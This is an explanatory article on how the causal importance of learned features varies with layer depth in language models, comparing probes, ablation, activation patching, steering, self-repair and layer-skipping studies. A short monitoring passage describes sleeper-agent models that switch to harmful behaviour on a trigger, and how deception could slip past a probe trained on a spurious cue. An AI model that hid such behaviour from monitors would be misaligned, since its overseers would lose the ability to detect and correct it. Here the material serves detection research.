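# How the causal importance of learned features varies with network depth

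## What a feature is, and four ways to measure its importance

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. It does this through a stack of layers, which build up an internal description of the text step by step. GPT-2 Small, an early model that researchers still use because it takes little compute to study, has 12 layers, and the larger Gemma-2-9B has 42. The internal description may contain traces of the language of the text, the city it mentions, or the fact that the model is about to refuse a request. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such traces and try to work out which of them the model's behaviour depends on.

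Depth matters because the same property is often detectable at many layers. If a researcher finds a feature for "this request is harmful" at layer 10 and again at layer 30, the model's refusal may depend on either one or on both. A natural guess is that the middle layers determine what the model will do and the last layers only turn the result into words. Testing this guess takes care because the usual measures of importance can rank the same two features in opposite orders.

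### How the layers add up

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and this vector is the starting state for that token's position in the text. Every layer then adds to it. In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, the step from one layer to the next comes to

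h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the state on entry to layer l, with one vector for each token position. The layer's attention part computes a(l), an update for each position, from the states at that position and earlier ones. It is the only part of the layer that moves information between tokens. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then computes m(l) by transforming the sum h(l) + a(l) at each position separately. Both parts take a rescaled ("normalised") copy of the state as input, but add their outputs to the state itself.

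Researchers call this running state the residual stream. After L layers, the final state h(L) equals the starting vector h(0) plus every a(l) and m(l). In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this sum as central to the whole approach because it lets researchers split a model's computation into separate contributions. Since each layer only adds to the stream, it can remove what an earlier layer wrote only by adding its negative. The state also grows as these additions accumulate, so an addition of a given size changes the state's direction less in late layers than in early ones.

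After the last layer, the model normalises h(L) once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. This produces the logits, which are raw scores for the possible next tokens, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. As long as the scaling factor in the normalisation stays fixed, adding a given vector to h(L) adds a fixed amount to each logit. This is why Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer to measure effects in logits, and especially in the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one. In contrast, a component that adds 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

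Layer numbers aren't directly comparable between models with different numbers of layers, so it helps to use relative depth, a layer's number divided by the number of layers in the network. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 21 of 42 both have a relative depth of 0.5. There is some evidence that layers at the same relative depth are comparable. Csordás and colleagues fitted a linear map from each layer of a shallow Qwen model to each layer of a deeper one, which shared its vocabulary but was trained separately. The maps predicted best between layers at the same relative depth, which suggests that the deeper model spreads much the same computation over more layers.

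### Features, and the tools for finding them

Researchers have often found neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, so much of the field works with directions rather than single neurons. A direction is a vector v of length 1 in the space of possible states, and the dot product h(l)·v measures how strongly a state points along it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) repeats an old example from the word vectors of 2013, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" works as a direction for gender. According to the superposition hypothesis, which has support but no proof in large models, networks fit in more such directions than they have dimensions by letting the directions be only nearly perpendicular.

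A feature is a direction in a layer's activations that stands for some property of the input or of the model's state. (Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input, unlike its weights, which stay the same from one input to the next.) Definitions differ on whether a feature must have a causal effect. Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict a concept and to influence its expression. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a purely geometric definition and leaves open whether a given feature means or does anything. The geometric definition is better for comparing layers. If a direction needed a causal effect to count as a feature, every layer's features would have one by definition, and a layer whose directions were readable but had no effect would count as having no features.

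To find features without a list of concepts in hand, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large stock of directions while using only a few of them for any one input. After training it splits each state approximately into a weighted sum,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

in which each d is a feature direction and each f is the current strength of that feature, zero for nearly all of them. The stock is big. The SAEs that Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, examined hold between 16,384 and 32,768 features per layer, for states of between 768 and 4,096 numbers. Someone then has to look at the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a label. Joshi and colleagues warn against reading too much into the result. A good SAE shows that these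 directions rebuild the activations economically, and another set of directions might do that about as well.

A probe is a small classifier for a property that the researcher chooses in advance. It is often linear, with a direction w and an offset b, and computes a score w·h(l) + b from the state h(l) at one layer. The researcher fits w and b on labelled examples, such as prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered. A common measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

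The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own unembedding to the state at an intermediate layer, as if the network stopped there, and shows which tokens would score highest at that point. Early layers usually give a wide range of candidates, which later layers narrow down. However, a middle layer may hold information in a form that the unembedding cannot decode properly, in which case the lens output looks like noise.

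### Four questions behind one word

Suppose a researcher has a direction for refusal at some layer and wants to know how important it is. The researcher can measure at least four things, and knowing one result is little help in predicting the others.

**Decodability** is how well a probe can read the property at that layer. A high score needs checking, because a flexible enough classifier can learn almost anything. Barez and colleagues describe a control in which the researcher trains the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. A probe that passes supports the claim that the property is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes it, a distinction Joshi and colleagues illustrate with refusal. Earlier layers might hold some other concept that produces both the refusal and the pattern at this layer, and the pattern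 itself might have no further effect. Information can also be left over from an earlier step, with no later layer using it.

**Necessity** concerns what goes wrong without the feature. The test is ablation: delete the feature and see what changes. For a direction v of length 1, the deletion replaces the state h with

h − (h·v)v

which leaves everything in the state except its component along v. Some researchers put in an average value, or a value from another prompt, in place of zero, since zero has no special meaning to the network and may be a value that the later layers never normally receive. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as the share of performance that the deletion destroys. If a model refuses 80% of harmful requests when intact and 20% after the ablation, the score is 1 − 20/80, or 0.75. They recommend deleting random components of the same size for comparison, because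 any damage to a network may do some harm. A score of zero is harder to interpret than it looks: the feature may be idle, or the model may have a second copy of the information.

**Sufficiency** is whether adding the feature produces the behaviour. The usual test is activation patching, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes in three runs. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the researcher stores its activations. In the corrupted run, it reads "The Colosseum is in". The patched run uses the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one chosen activation with its stored value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now completes the sentence with "Paris", the patched activation was enough to produce that answer. The score is based on the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" in each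 run. If this difference is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run, the patch has recovered 3.5 of the 7 points that separate clean from corrupted, which gives a score of 0.5. The score holds only for the contrast between those two prompts, and a patch in a late layer also carries over the results of every earlier layer.

Barez and colleagues also give a stricter test of sufficiency, which few single features could pass. The researcher replaces everything outside the chosen part and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

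**Steering** increases a feature beyond the level the input produces. The researcher replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and checks whether behaviour changes with α. The results can disagree with those of the other three methods. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which a probe detects a concept accurately, yet steering along the same direction doesn't reliably change behaviour. A direction that does steer a model towards refusal may not be the only or main way the model represents refusal. A large α can also push the state outside the range that ordinary text produces, where the later layers' response may be a poor guide to what they do in normal use.

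A component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it, or sufficient without being necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two simple circuits. In an AND circuit, component C is active only if both A and B are. Corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, so A is necessary, but restoring A alone in a corrupted run has no effect because B is still corrupted. In an OR circuit, C is active if either A or B is. Restoring A alone is enough to recover the behaviour, but corrupting A alone changes nothing because B still activates C. A researcher who only ablates will therefore miss A in the OR circuit, and one who only patches clean activations into corrupted runs will miss it in the AND circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda see both patterns in real transformers. An attention component that depends on an earlier one behaves like the AND circuit, and a component with a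 backup behaves like the OR circuit.

### Direct effects and effects through later layers

Ablation, patching and steering all change activations at one layer and measure the effect on the output. The change reaches the output by two routes. The residual stream carries it directly to the unembedding. The change also alters the input to the attention blocks and MLPs in the layers in between, which affects what they add to the stream.

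*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) takes its definitions from the statistical theory of causation. The total effect of changing an activation is the change in the output when every later component can respond. The direct effect is the change in the output when all other components are held at their values from the original run. The indirect effect, which passes through later layers, is the total effect minus the direct effect. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) describes a way to measure these effects. Subtracting a component's output from the residual stream just before the final normalisation, and adding its output from the other run, gives the direct effect, because no layers remain to react to the swap. Swapping the same output at the component's usual place in the stack gives the total effect, and the difference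 between the two is the indirect effect.

The logit lens applies the unembedding to a vector from the residual stream, which doesn't require a second run of the model. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), this measures the vector's direct effect on the output but not its effect through later layers. A feature that scores zero on the logit lens may therefore still have a large effect on the output.

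A feature's depth affects both routes. In a model with 40 layers, a feature in the state h(10), at relative depth 0.25, has 30 layers left to act through, and any of them may turn it into something else. A feature in h(38) has only two layers left, so it acts mostly through the unembedding and must be in a form the unembedding can use. McGrath and colleagues found roughly this pattern in Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind. Deleting an early layer had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, while deleting a very late layer had almost only a direct effect. The same seems to be true of single features, since Cho and colleagues report that deleting early features disrupts the layers that follow, while deleting late ones changes the output directly.

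A feature's direct effect reaches only the next token after its own position. The feature can influence later tokens only through attention in a later layer or by changing the next token, which then becomes part of the model's input. A feature written by the last layer has no attention above it, so it can affect the rest of the answer only by changing the next token. The architecture alone therefore gives earlier features an advantage on any measure that counts later tokens.

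The Jacobian lens, a recent tool, measures how a small change in an intermediate state alters the final states at the same position and all later ones, averaged over many prompts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes it as looking, for each word in Claude's vocabulary, for the internal activity that makes the word more likely to appear later, whether or not it comes next. Barez and colleagues report that in Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lens's readings are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way up the network. Below that range they are noisy, and above it they converge towards the word the model is about to produce. The layers where the lens is most informative may not be the ones with the most influence.

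### When a backup hides the damage

Later layers can also respond to a deletion by making up for it. Researchers call this self-repair, and McGrath and colleagues reduce it to a toy model with one input u. Component x passes the input on, so that x = u, and the output is

y = x + f(x, u)

where f is a later component that receives both x and u. For self-repair, let f equal 0 as long as x = u, and let it equal u otherwise. In the intact network y = u, and all of it comes from x. Now set x to 0. The later component switches on and supplies u, and the output does not move. Ablation gives x an importance of zero although x was doing all the work.

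A second version of the toy example gives the same result for a different reason. Let f = −x, so that the later component always cancels x and the output is 0 with or without x. In real networks, cancellation and compensation can occur together, and compensation is rarely complete. In the middle layers of Chinchilla 7B, for example, later components restored about 70% of the lost logits.

This can reverse a comparison between layers. In a hypothetical example, two features both raise the logit of the correct next token.

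| Change in the correct token's logit | Early feature | Late feature |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Effect through later layers | 1.8 | 0 |
| Whole contribution in the intact model | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Amount a backup restores after deletion | 1.5 | 0 |
| Drop that ablation measures | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The logit lens measures direct effects, and by that measure the late feature appears six times as important as the early one. If we count everything each feature contributes in the intact model, the early feature ranks higher, with 2.0 compared to 1.2 for the late feature. Ablation ranks the late feature higher again, because deleting the early feature removes 2.0 but the backup restores 1.5, leaving a net loss of only 0.5.

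All of these numbers are valid. The total effect of the deletion, as McGrath and colleagues define it, is 0.5, because their definition lets every later component respond, including the backup. The effect through later layers is then 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, the net result of a loss of 1.8 and a gain of 1.5. The right number for predicting how the model would perform without the feature is 0.5. Someone who wants to know what the answer depended on in the ordinary run should use 2.0 instead, and can find it by recording the direct effect of every later component before and after the deletion, which shows the backup's contribution rising. Patching might also find the 2.0, since inserting the early feature could have its full effect if the corrupted prompt leaves the backup with nothing to supply.

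Self-repair compensates for deleting early and middle features more than for deleting late ones, because only layers after the deleted feature can make up for its loss, and the final layer has none after it. A finding that late deletions do more harm is therefore weak evidence that late features matter more, unless the researcher has also checked how later layers responded to the early deletions.

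### A question that evidence can decide

We can't say whether features at intermediate layers carry more causal weight than features near the output until we define the terms. To make the question testable, we fix a model and an outcome, then use the same method to find features at intermediate layers, say at relative depths from 0.3 to 0.7, and near the output, above 0.8. We intervene on all of them in the same way, with a change of the same size relative to the state. We subtract the effect of a change of that size in a random direction at the same layer, then compare the averages for the two groups. If the intermediate features have the larger average effect, they carry more causal weight for that outcome under that kind of intervention.

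The outcome could be the logit of the next token, the computations of later layers, words later in the text, or some behaviour of the whole answer, such as whether it contains a lie. The architecture gives reason to expect the most important features to differ between these four outcomes, because late features have the shortest path to the next token and almost no path to anything else.

This matters for monitoring because a monitor that reads a model's internals has to read them at some layer, and it should catch what the output does not show. Barez and colleagues list intents hidden from outputs, such as deception, among the cases where looking inside a model is most needed. They cite a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears and then switch to a harmful policy. Linear probes on the residual stream detected the hidden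 behaviour, even though the examples used to fit the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful acts.

Even for a monitor that only reads activations, the layer where a probe best decodes deception may not be the right one, because the probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanied deception in the training examples. If the model deceives in a new situation where that cue is absent, the monitor will miss it. Monitoring a feature that the deceptive behaviour depends on reduces this risk, though the model may have another route to the same behaviour. Very late layers are also less useful because much of what they encode is the next word, which anyone can see once the model writes it.

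## Skipping whole layers

The crudest way to compare depths is to remove a layer and measure how much worse the model performs. This requires no list of features or labelled examples. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, a researcher can drop what layer s adds and pass the state on unchanged, so that h(s+1) = h(s). The later layers then run as usual on the altered input.

### What a model can lose

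In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted each layer in turn from several GPT-2 and Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, and also swapped neighbouring layers. The models kept between 72% and 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, and models with more layers lost less. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, so their order can't matter very much. Changes at either end did more harm. Without its first layer, a model spread its predictions over a huge range of tokens, and Pythia models failed in the same way when the last two layers were swapped.

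From this and other evidence, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages. The first layers join word fragments into words and names. The next layers build features. Probes improve in this second stage and patching has its largest effects, although the logit lens shows almost no progress towards the next token. In the third stage, which starts about halfway up, the model turns these features into predictions. Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens become more common until about 85% of the way up. In the last layers, which form the fourth stage, neurons that lower scores outnumber them. Lad and colleagues call the evidence tentative and the boundaries fuzzy, but the scheme matches the natural guess that the middle layers determine what the model will say and the last layers determine how it is worded.

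Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole blocks of layers. For each block size, they measured the angle between the state entering each block and the state leaving it, deleted the block with the smallest angle, and in some cases "healed" the model with a little further training. The smallest angles were mostly in the deeper layers, but the last layer changed the state a great deal. As they removed more layers, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed nearly flat and then fell suddenly to chance level. The drop came after they had removed 45–55% of the layers in the Llama-2 family, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen family.

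Other results in the same work suggest that late layers still matter. Any amount of pruning made Llama-2-70B worse at GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and HellaSwag (common-sense sentence completion). The choice of block mattered too. When Gromov and colleagues simply cut from the second-to-last layer downwards, without healing, even the knowledge scores dropped quickly. Multiple-choice scores can also miss some of the damage, since the model only has to rank the right option above three others. The error in next-token prediction rose steadily as they removed more layers, even after healing.

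### Which layers the later ones build on

If a deletion study records only the final answer, its results don't show whether a layer produced information that later layers use or adjusted the output directly. Csordás and colleagues distinguished these two effects, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, an open Meta model with 80 layers. They used 10 random GSM8K problems because earlier studies had found that removing layers harmed maths the most.

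They first ran a problem through the intact model and recorded the state h(l) at every layer. Then they ran the same text again, skipped layer s, and recorded the new states h′(l). For each later layer l they computed

change = ‖(h(l+1) − h(l)) − (h′(l+1) − h′(l))‖ / ‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The difference h(l+1) − h(l) is what layer l adds to the stream. A change of 0 means that layer l adds exactly what it added before, and a change of 1 means that its addition has shifted by as much as its own original length. Csordás and colleagues kept the largest value over all token positions and problems, on the reasoning that some late layers might serve a deep computation that comes up only rarely. With 10 problems, a maximum can also reflect one odd token, so their maps are better evidence for a broad contrast between regions than for the importance of any single layer.

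Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed much of what later layers added, while skipping one in the second half changed little of it. Skipping a late layer still altered the output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier one. The late layers therefore seem to work mostly in parallel, each adjusting the prediction without relying much on the others.

In a second version of the test, Csordás and colleagues skipped layer s at a chosen position in the text and at all earlier positions, then measured changes only at later positions. The skip could affect those later positions only through attention. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect there, except for a few layers at the very top, and it also changed later predictions much less than skipping a layer in the first half did.

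The architecture explains part of this drop, since a layer near the top has few attention layers above it. But that alone would produce a gradual decline, and the drop came near the middle, with some 40 layers still to go. The measure also compares layers pair by pair, so having fewer layers above doesn't lower the score of any one pair. Because the text was fixed in advance, the test leaves out the effect a late layer could have on everything written later by changing the next word.

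Observations of the intact model suggest the same boundary. Near the middle, the length of what each layer adds, relative to the state it adds to, falls sharply, especially for attention, and recovers only in the last few layers. After the earliest layers, most first-half additions point partly against the existing state, as if removing features from it, while second-half additions mostly reinforce it. When Csordás and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer, its predictions began to converge on the model's final ones at about the same depth, and its top five tokens began to overlap with the final top five.

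### Harder problems, same depth

If late layers combined the results of earlier ones, problems with more steps should require computation in deeper layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this on individual problems using a method they call residual erasure. They replaced the whole state at one token position, after one layer, with an average state from many GSM8K texts, and measured how much the answer's probabilities changed. This shows how deep into the network the model still uses the information at that position. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network and very little after it. Tokens from later steps of the calculation did not stay important into deeper layers than tokens from earlier steps. The pattern was less clear for a question that required two facts in sequence, but the second half of the network again had little effect.

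For a larger comparison they reduced each set of problems to one number, the depth score

d = Σ l·e(l) / Σ e(l)

Here e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l on later positions, so d is the average layer number weighted by effect. If layers 10 and 30 had equal effects and the rest had none, d would be 20. The score d did not rise with the number of linked facts needed to answer MQuAKE questions, or with the difficulty rating of MATH problems, in tests with 20 examples at each level.

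The models can still reason in steps by writing intermediate results into the text and reading them back. These findings suggest only that the models do little extra chaining of steps within a single pass. This doesn't seem to be a fixed limit of transformers. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more layers for later steps, though this finding rests on their interpretation of a few examples.

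### Why a late layer changes the state less

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short derivation of how fast the residual stream grows with depth. Suppose that L layers have each added a vector of length 1 in an independent random direction. On average the cross terms vanish and the squared lengths add up:

E‖h‖² = 1 + 1 + … + 1 = L

After L layers, the state therefore has a length of about √L. A new addition of length 1, at right angles to the state, turns it by an angle whose tangent is 1/√L. This angle is about 27 degrees after 4 layers and about 7 degrees after 64. If the additions partly line up with the state, the state grows faster.

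A late layer could in principle make up for this by adding a longer vector. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, give two reasons this is hard in the usual design. Because a layer's input is normalised, the layer needs larger weights to produce a longer output, and weight decay, a standard part of training, penalises large weights. Normalisation also removes the state's length from the layer's input, so the layer can match the typical length across tokens but can't adjust to a token whose state is unusually long.

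Researchers don't yet know how much of the pattern is due to this design. Figliolia and Millidge built a network that scales each addition to the current state, which evened out the layers' contributions and improved training most in the deepest models. In *Attention Residuals* (2026), Kimi Team changed the residual connections of a 48-billion-parameter model and also got more even contributions and better scores. A simpler fix divides each layer's normalised input by the square root of the layer's depth, but *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that this did not increase the use of late layers. Adding layers gradually during training mostly did. The weakness of late layers thus comes partly from how developers build and train models, and newer designs may show less of it.

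A small change in the direction of the hidden state can still have a large effect on the next word. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a small addition along the difference between their output vectors can determine which one scores higher. Late layers can therefore have little effect on neighbouring layers and still matter for the current prediction.

### Other models

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated the tests on Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and on versions trained to reason at length before answering. Larger models had more layers in the weak second phase, but the phase took up a similar share of the network. Neither reasoning training nor harder tasks, up to the AIME mathematics competition, changed much where the phase began.

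Where it starts depends heavily on the definition. Hu and colleagues used three, and across their models and tasks these gave the following relative depths:

| Sign that the second phase has begun | Relative depth |
|---|---|
| Additions switch from opposing the state to reinforcing it | 0.43–0.75 |
| Gap between the logit lens and the final prediction falls below half its maximum | 0.75–0.95, with one outlier at 0.07 |
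| Overlap between the lens's top five tokens and the final five passes 0.3 | 0.86–0.97 |

A layer at a relative depth of 0.8 therefore comes after the change in the first row and, in most of these models, before the change in the last row. Hu and colleagues describe the lens measures as somewhat unstable. Still, the lens can't yet decode the output in much of the second half, so it is too simple to say that this half only refines the output.

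The strongest exception, Qwen 3 32B, comes from the original work. Its early layers hardly used one another's results from earlier tokens. The model began to combine information across tokens only around layer 40 of 64, and from there on all the preceding layers mattered. This contradicts the idea that the early layers always combine information across tokens. The late layers still had little effect on later tokens, so the model fits the claim about layers near the output.

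*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing intermediate layers disturbed later computation more than removing the outermost layers at either end. One of its tests removed a layer only while the model processed the prompt, to see whether what the layer had written there still mattered during the answer. In Llama, the effects were again stronger in the intermediate layers. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applied the skip test to models trained on protein sequences and found that skipping late layers had little effect in all of them, though in one, ESM3, skipping early layers also had fairly little effect.

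### When later layers compensate

Self-repair can distort these comparisons between layers. McGrath and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of it in 2023, after researchers had seen backup components in GPT-2 Small on one narrow task. They tested Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. At the last token of each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention block or MLP with its output from 15 other prompts, and they repeated this for each of the 32 layers. They then measured how much the leading token's logit dropped and how the direct effect of every later component changed.

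For most layers and prompts, deleting a layer lowered the leading token's score by less than the layer's direct effect, even though a deletion removes that effect and may also break later computations. When McGrath and colleagues removed the attention output at layer 18, for example, attention at layer 20 contributed more than before, while most other attention layers hardly changed. The late MLPs, which lower the leading token's score in the intact model, lowered it less after the deletion. The compensation was most regular at layer 23, a relative depth of 0.72, where a straight line relating the deleted layer's direct effect to the compensation explained 92% of the variance.

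With the 70% compensation mentioned earlier, skipping a middle layer that directly adds 2 logits would make it seem to add only 0.6. Some researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

Self-repair affects the two measures of Csordás and colleagues in opposite ways. When later layers compensate for a skipped layer, they shrink its apparent effect on the output. But they compensate by changing what they add, which counts as an effect on later computation. An early layer can therefore score low on the first measure and high on the second if later layers compensate for it well.

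In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part, rather than whole layers, and used ordinary text rather than factual prompts. They still found self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, and the model did better without the head. Some of the repair came from the final normalisation rather than from backup by other components. Removing a head usually shortens the final state, and the normalisation then scales up everything that remains. By a rough estimate, this rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect. It also allows heads in the final layer to show self-repair, although no layer comes after them.

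Self-repair doesn't always make ablation understate a layer's importance. If a later component normally cancels part of the layer's effect, deleting the layer also reduces that cancellation. Ablation then gives the layer's correct net contribution, and the direct effect overstates it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found strong evidence for standing opposition. They used four models that judged statements true or false, in each of which one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (the value for the opposite verdict), and measured the contribution E of each of 81 later directions. A backup that switches on should stay flat and then jump. Most of the contributions followed a straight line,

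E = own + γλ

with a slope γ that was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81. For 52 of these the slope was negative, so the direction opposed the signal or supported the verdict less when the signal was strong. Ahmad and colleagues had picked directions that write words for truth or falsehood, and the share of opponents may be different elsewhere.

Opposition doesn't seem to explain all of the repair. In GPT-2 XL, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divided the repair into weaker suppression by known suppressor heads, changes in all other components, and normalisation. When ten heads were deleted, the other components supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. But that 0.51 is a net total and may include the effects of opponents of the kind Ahmad and colleagues describe. The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) could identify the components responsible. It deletes the main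 components first, then each remaining one in turn to see which have become more important.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found that compensation in an image model depended on what the deleted block had computed. The paper compared real deletions with random changes of equal size and found that the size of the disturbance did not account for the compensation.

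### A layer is not a feature

Skipping layer 60 removes only what layer 60 would have added to the residual stream. A feature that layer 25 wrote there passes through unchanged, and later layers can still use it. If skipping layer 60 does not reduce performance on some measure, the layer added little that mattered for that measure, but the residual stream at that depth may still contain a feature that the whole answer depends on.

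Residual erasure comes closer to testing the contents of the stream, because it replaces the entire state at one position. After the middle layers, replacing the states of earlier tokens has little effect on the model's output. The state at the position producing the next word still matters, because the logits are computed from it. This suggests that by the late layers, most of the information that determines the next word has collected at that position, whichever layers wrote it there.

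Skipping a layer can also hide the effects of features that the layer itself writes. If one feature raises a token's logit by 2 and another lowers it by 1.9, skipping the layer directly changes that logit by only 0.1, although removing either feature alone would change it by about 2.

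## Removing single features at every depth

Finding out whether a feature matters more at layer 10 or layer 30 requires deleting features one at a time at every layer. Cho and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind, mainly on Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

### One feature, one word

Comparing layers requires features that mean the same thing in every layer. Cho and colleagues chose single-token features, which respond to one word and its close variants, such as "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular". Deleting such a feature should lower the model's score for that word, a prediction that doesn't require interpreting the feature.

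They found these features by comparing each SAE direction with the embedding of every token, the vector that stands for the token at the bottom of the network. A feature counted if its direction resembled one token's embedding (a cosine similarity above 0.2) and its lead over the second-best token put it in the top 1% for its layer. Wherever such a feature was active, with strength f, they replaced the state h with

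h − f·d

where d is the feature's direction in the SAE. This differs from removing the whole component of h along d, because it takes out only the amount that the SAE assigns to this one feature. Cho and colleagues recorded how far the logit of the feature's own word fell, averaged over every position where the feature was active in 4,096 short passages of web text. For comparison, they deleted five other features of similar strength from the same SAE.

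The seven combinations of model and SAE tested at full depth have 208 layers in all. In 178 of them, deleting single-token features lowered the word's logit significantly more than deleting the controls did. Of the 30 layers where it didn't, 24 belong to Gemma-3-1B, the smallest of these models.

Most effects are tiny. In Gemma-2-2B, with the GemmaScope SAEs from Google DeepMind, deleting a feature lowered the word's logit by a median of 0.0024, compared with 0.00006 for a control. A minority of features account for the larger averages. Across all models, 58% of the features for numbers and digits moved the logit by more than 0.1, compared with 13% of those for ordinary nouns.

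### Two opposite gradients

Cho and colleagues measured two outcomes at each depth. One was the damage to the word's own logit at the end of the network. The other was the total disruption of later layers, which they tracked by applying the logit lens at those layers before and after the deletion. For Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, they used GemmaScope and a second set of SAEs of a type called BatchTopK:

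| | GemmaScope | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the word's logit, first quarter of layers | −0.020 | −0.006 |
| Change in the word's logit, last quarter | −0.262 | −0.182 |
| Disruption of later layers, first quarter | 29,000 | 64,000 |
| Disruption of later layers, last quarter | 4,000 | 4,000 |

Deleting a late feature did 13 times as much damage to the word's own logit as deleting an early one under GemmaScope, and 30 times as much under BatchTopK. The rank correlation between depth and damage, which would be 1 if damage rose at every step, was 0.70 under GemmaScope and 0.97 under BatchTopK. It was 0.81 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.61 in Gemma-3-1B under GemmaScope. In Gemma-3-1B, late deletions did only three to four times as much damage as early ones. Early deletions, however, disrupted later layers more than late deletions did, by a factor of 4 to 16 in the two smaller Gemma models.

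The late peak may be due in large part to what the test measures, which is whether deleting a feature makes its word less likely to come next. An early feature for "triangle" is active when the model has just read "triangle", and there is little reason why deleting it should make a second "triangle" less likely. If the deletion removed information about the word just read, it would mostly harm predictions of other words, which the test leaves out. A late feature for "triangle" is more likely to be active when the model is about to write the word, which is when the test can best detect the effect of deleting it.

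### Input features and output features

Other evidence from Gemma models supports this reading. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which mainly promote the words it writes. For each feature, they used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens its direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much probability the top-ranked token on the list gained when they strongly amplified the feature while the model continued a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".

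They sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the network, features tended to have high input scores but near-zero output scores. In the last third, the pattern reversed.

An example from Arad and colleagues shows how a measure can miss an early feature's effect. A layer-8 feature that was active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When they amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A test that measured only the score of "primary" would have found almost no effect. A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an output score of 0.81, and moderate amplification produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

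Features between about 50% and 66% of the way through the network scored low on both measures. They may still affect the output, because both scores rely on the logit lens and can miss features that act through later layers. The middle layers may well contain many such features, but these scores can't confirm it.

### Counting the layers above

The second gradient, the larger disruption from early deletions, has a simpler problem. Early features have more layers above them to disrupt, and Cho and colleagues report the total disruption without dividing it by the number of those layers. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature in the first quarter has about 22 layers above it on average, and one in the last quarter has about 3. If the total is a sum over later layers, as it seems to be, deleting a first-quarter feature would cause about 7 times as much disruption as deleting a last-quarter one, even if every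 deletion disturbed each later layer equally.

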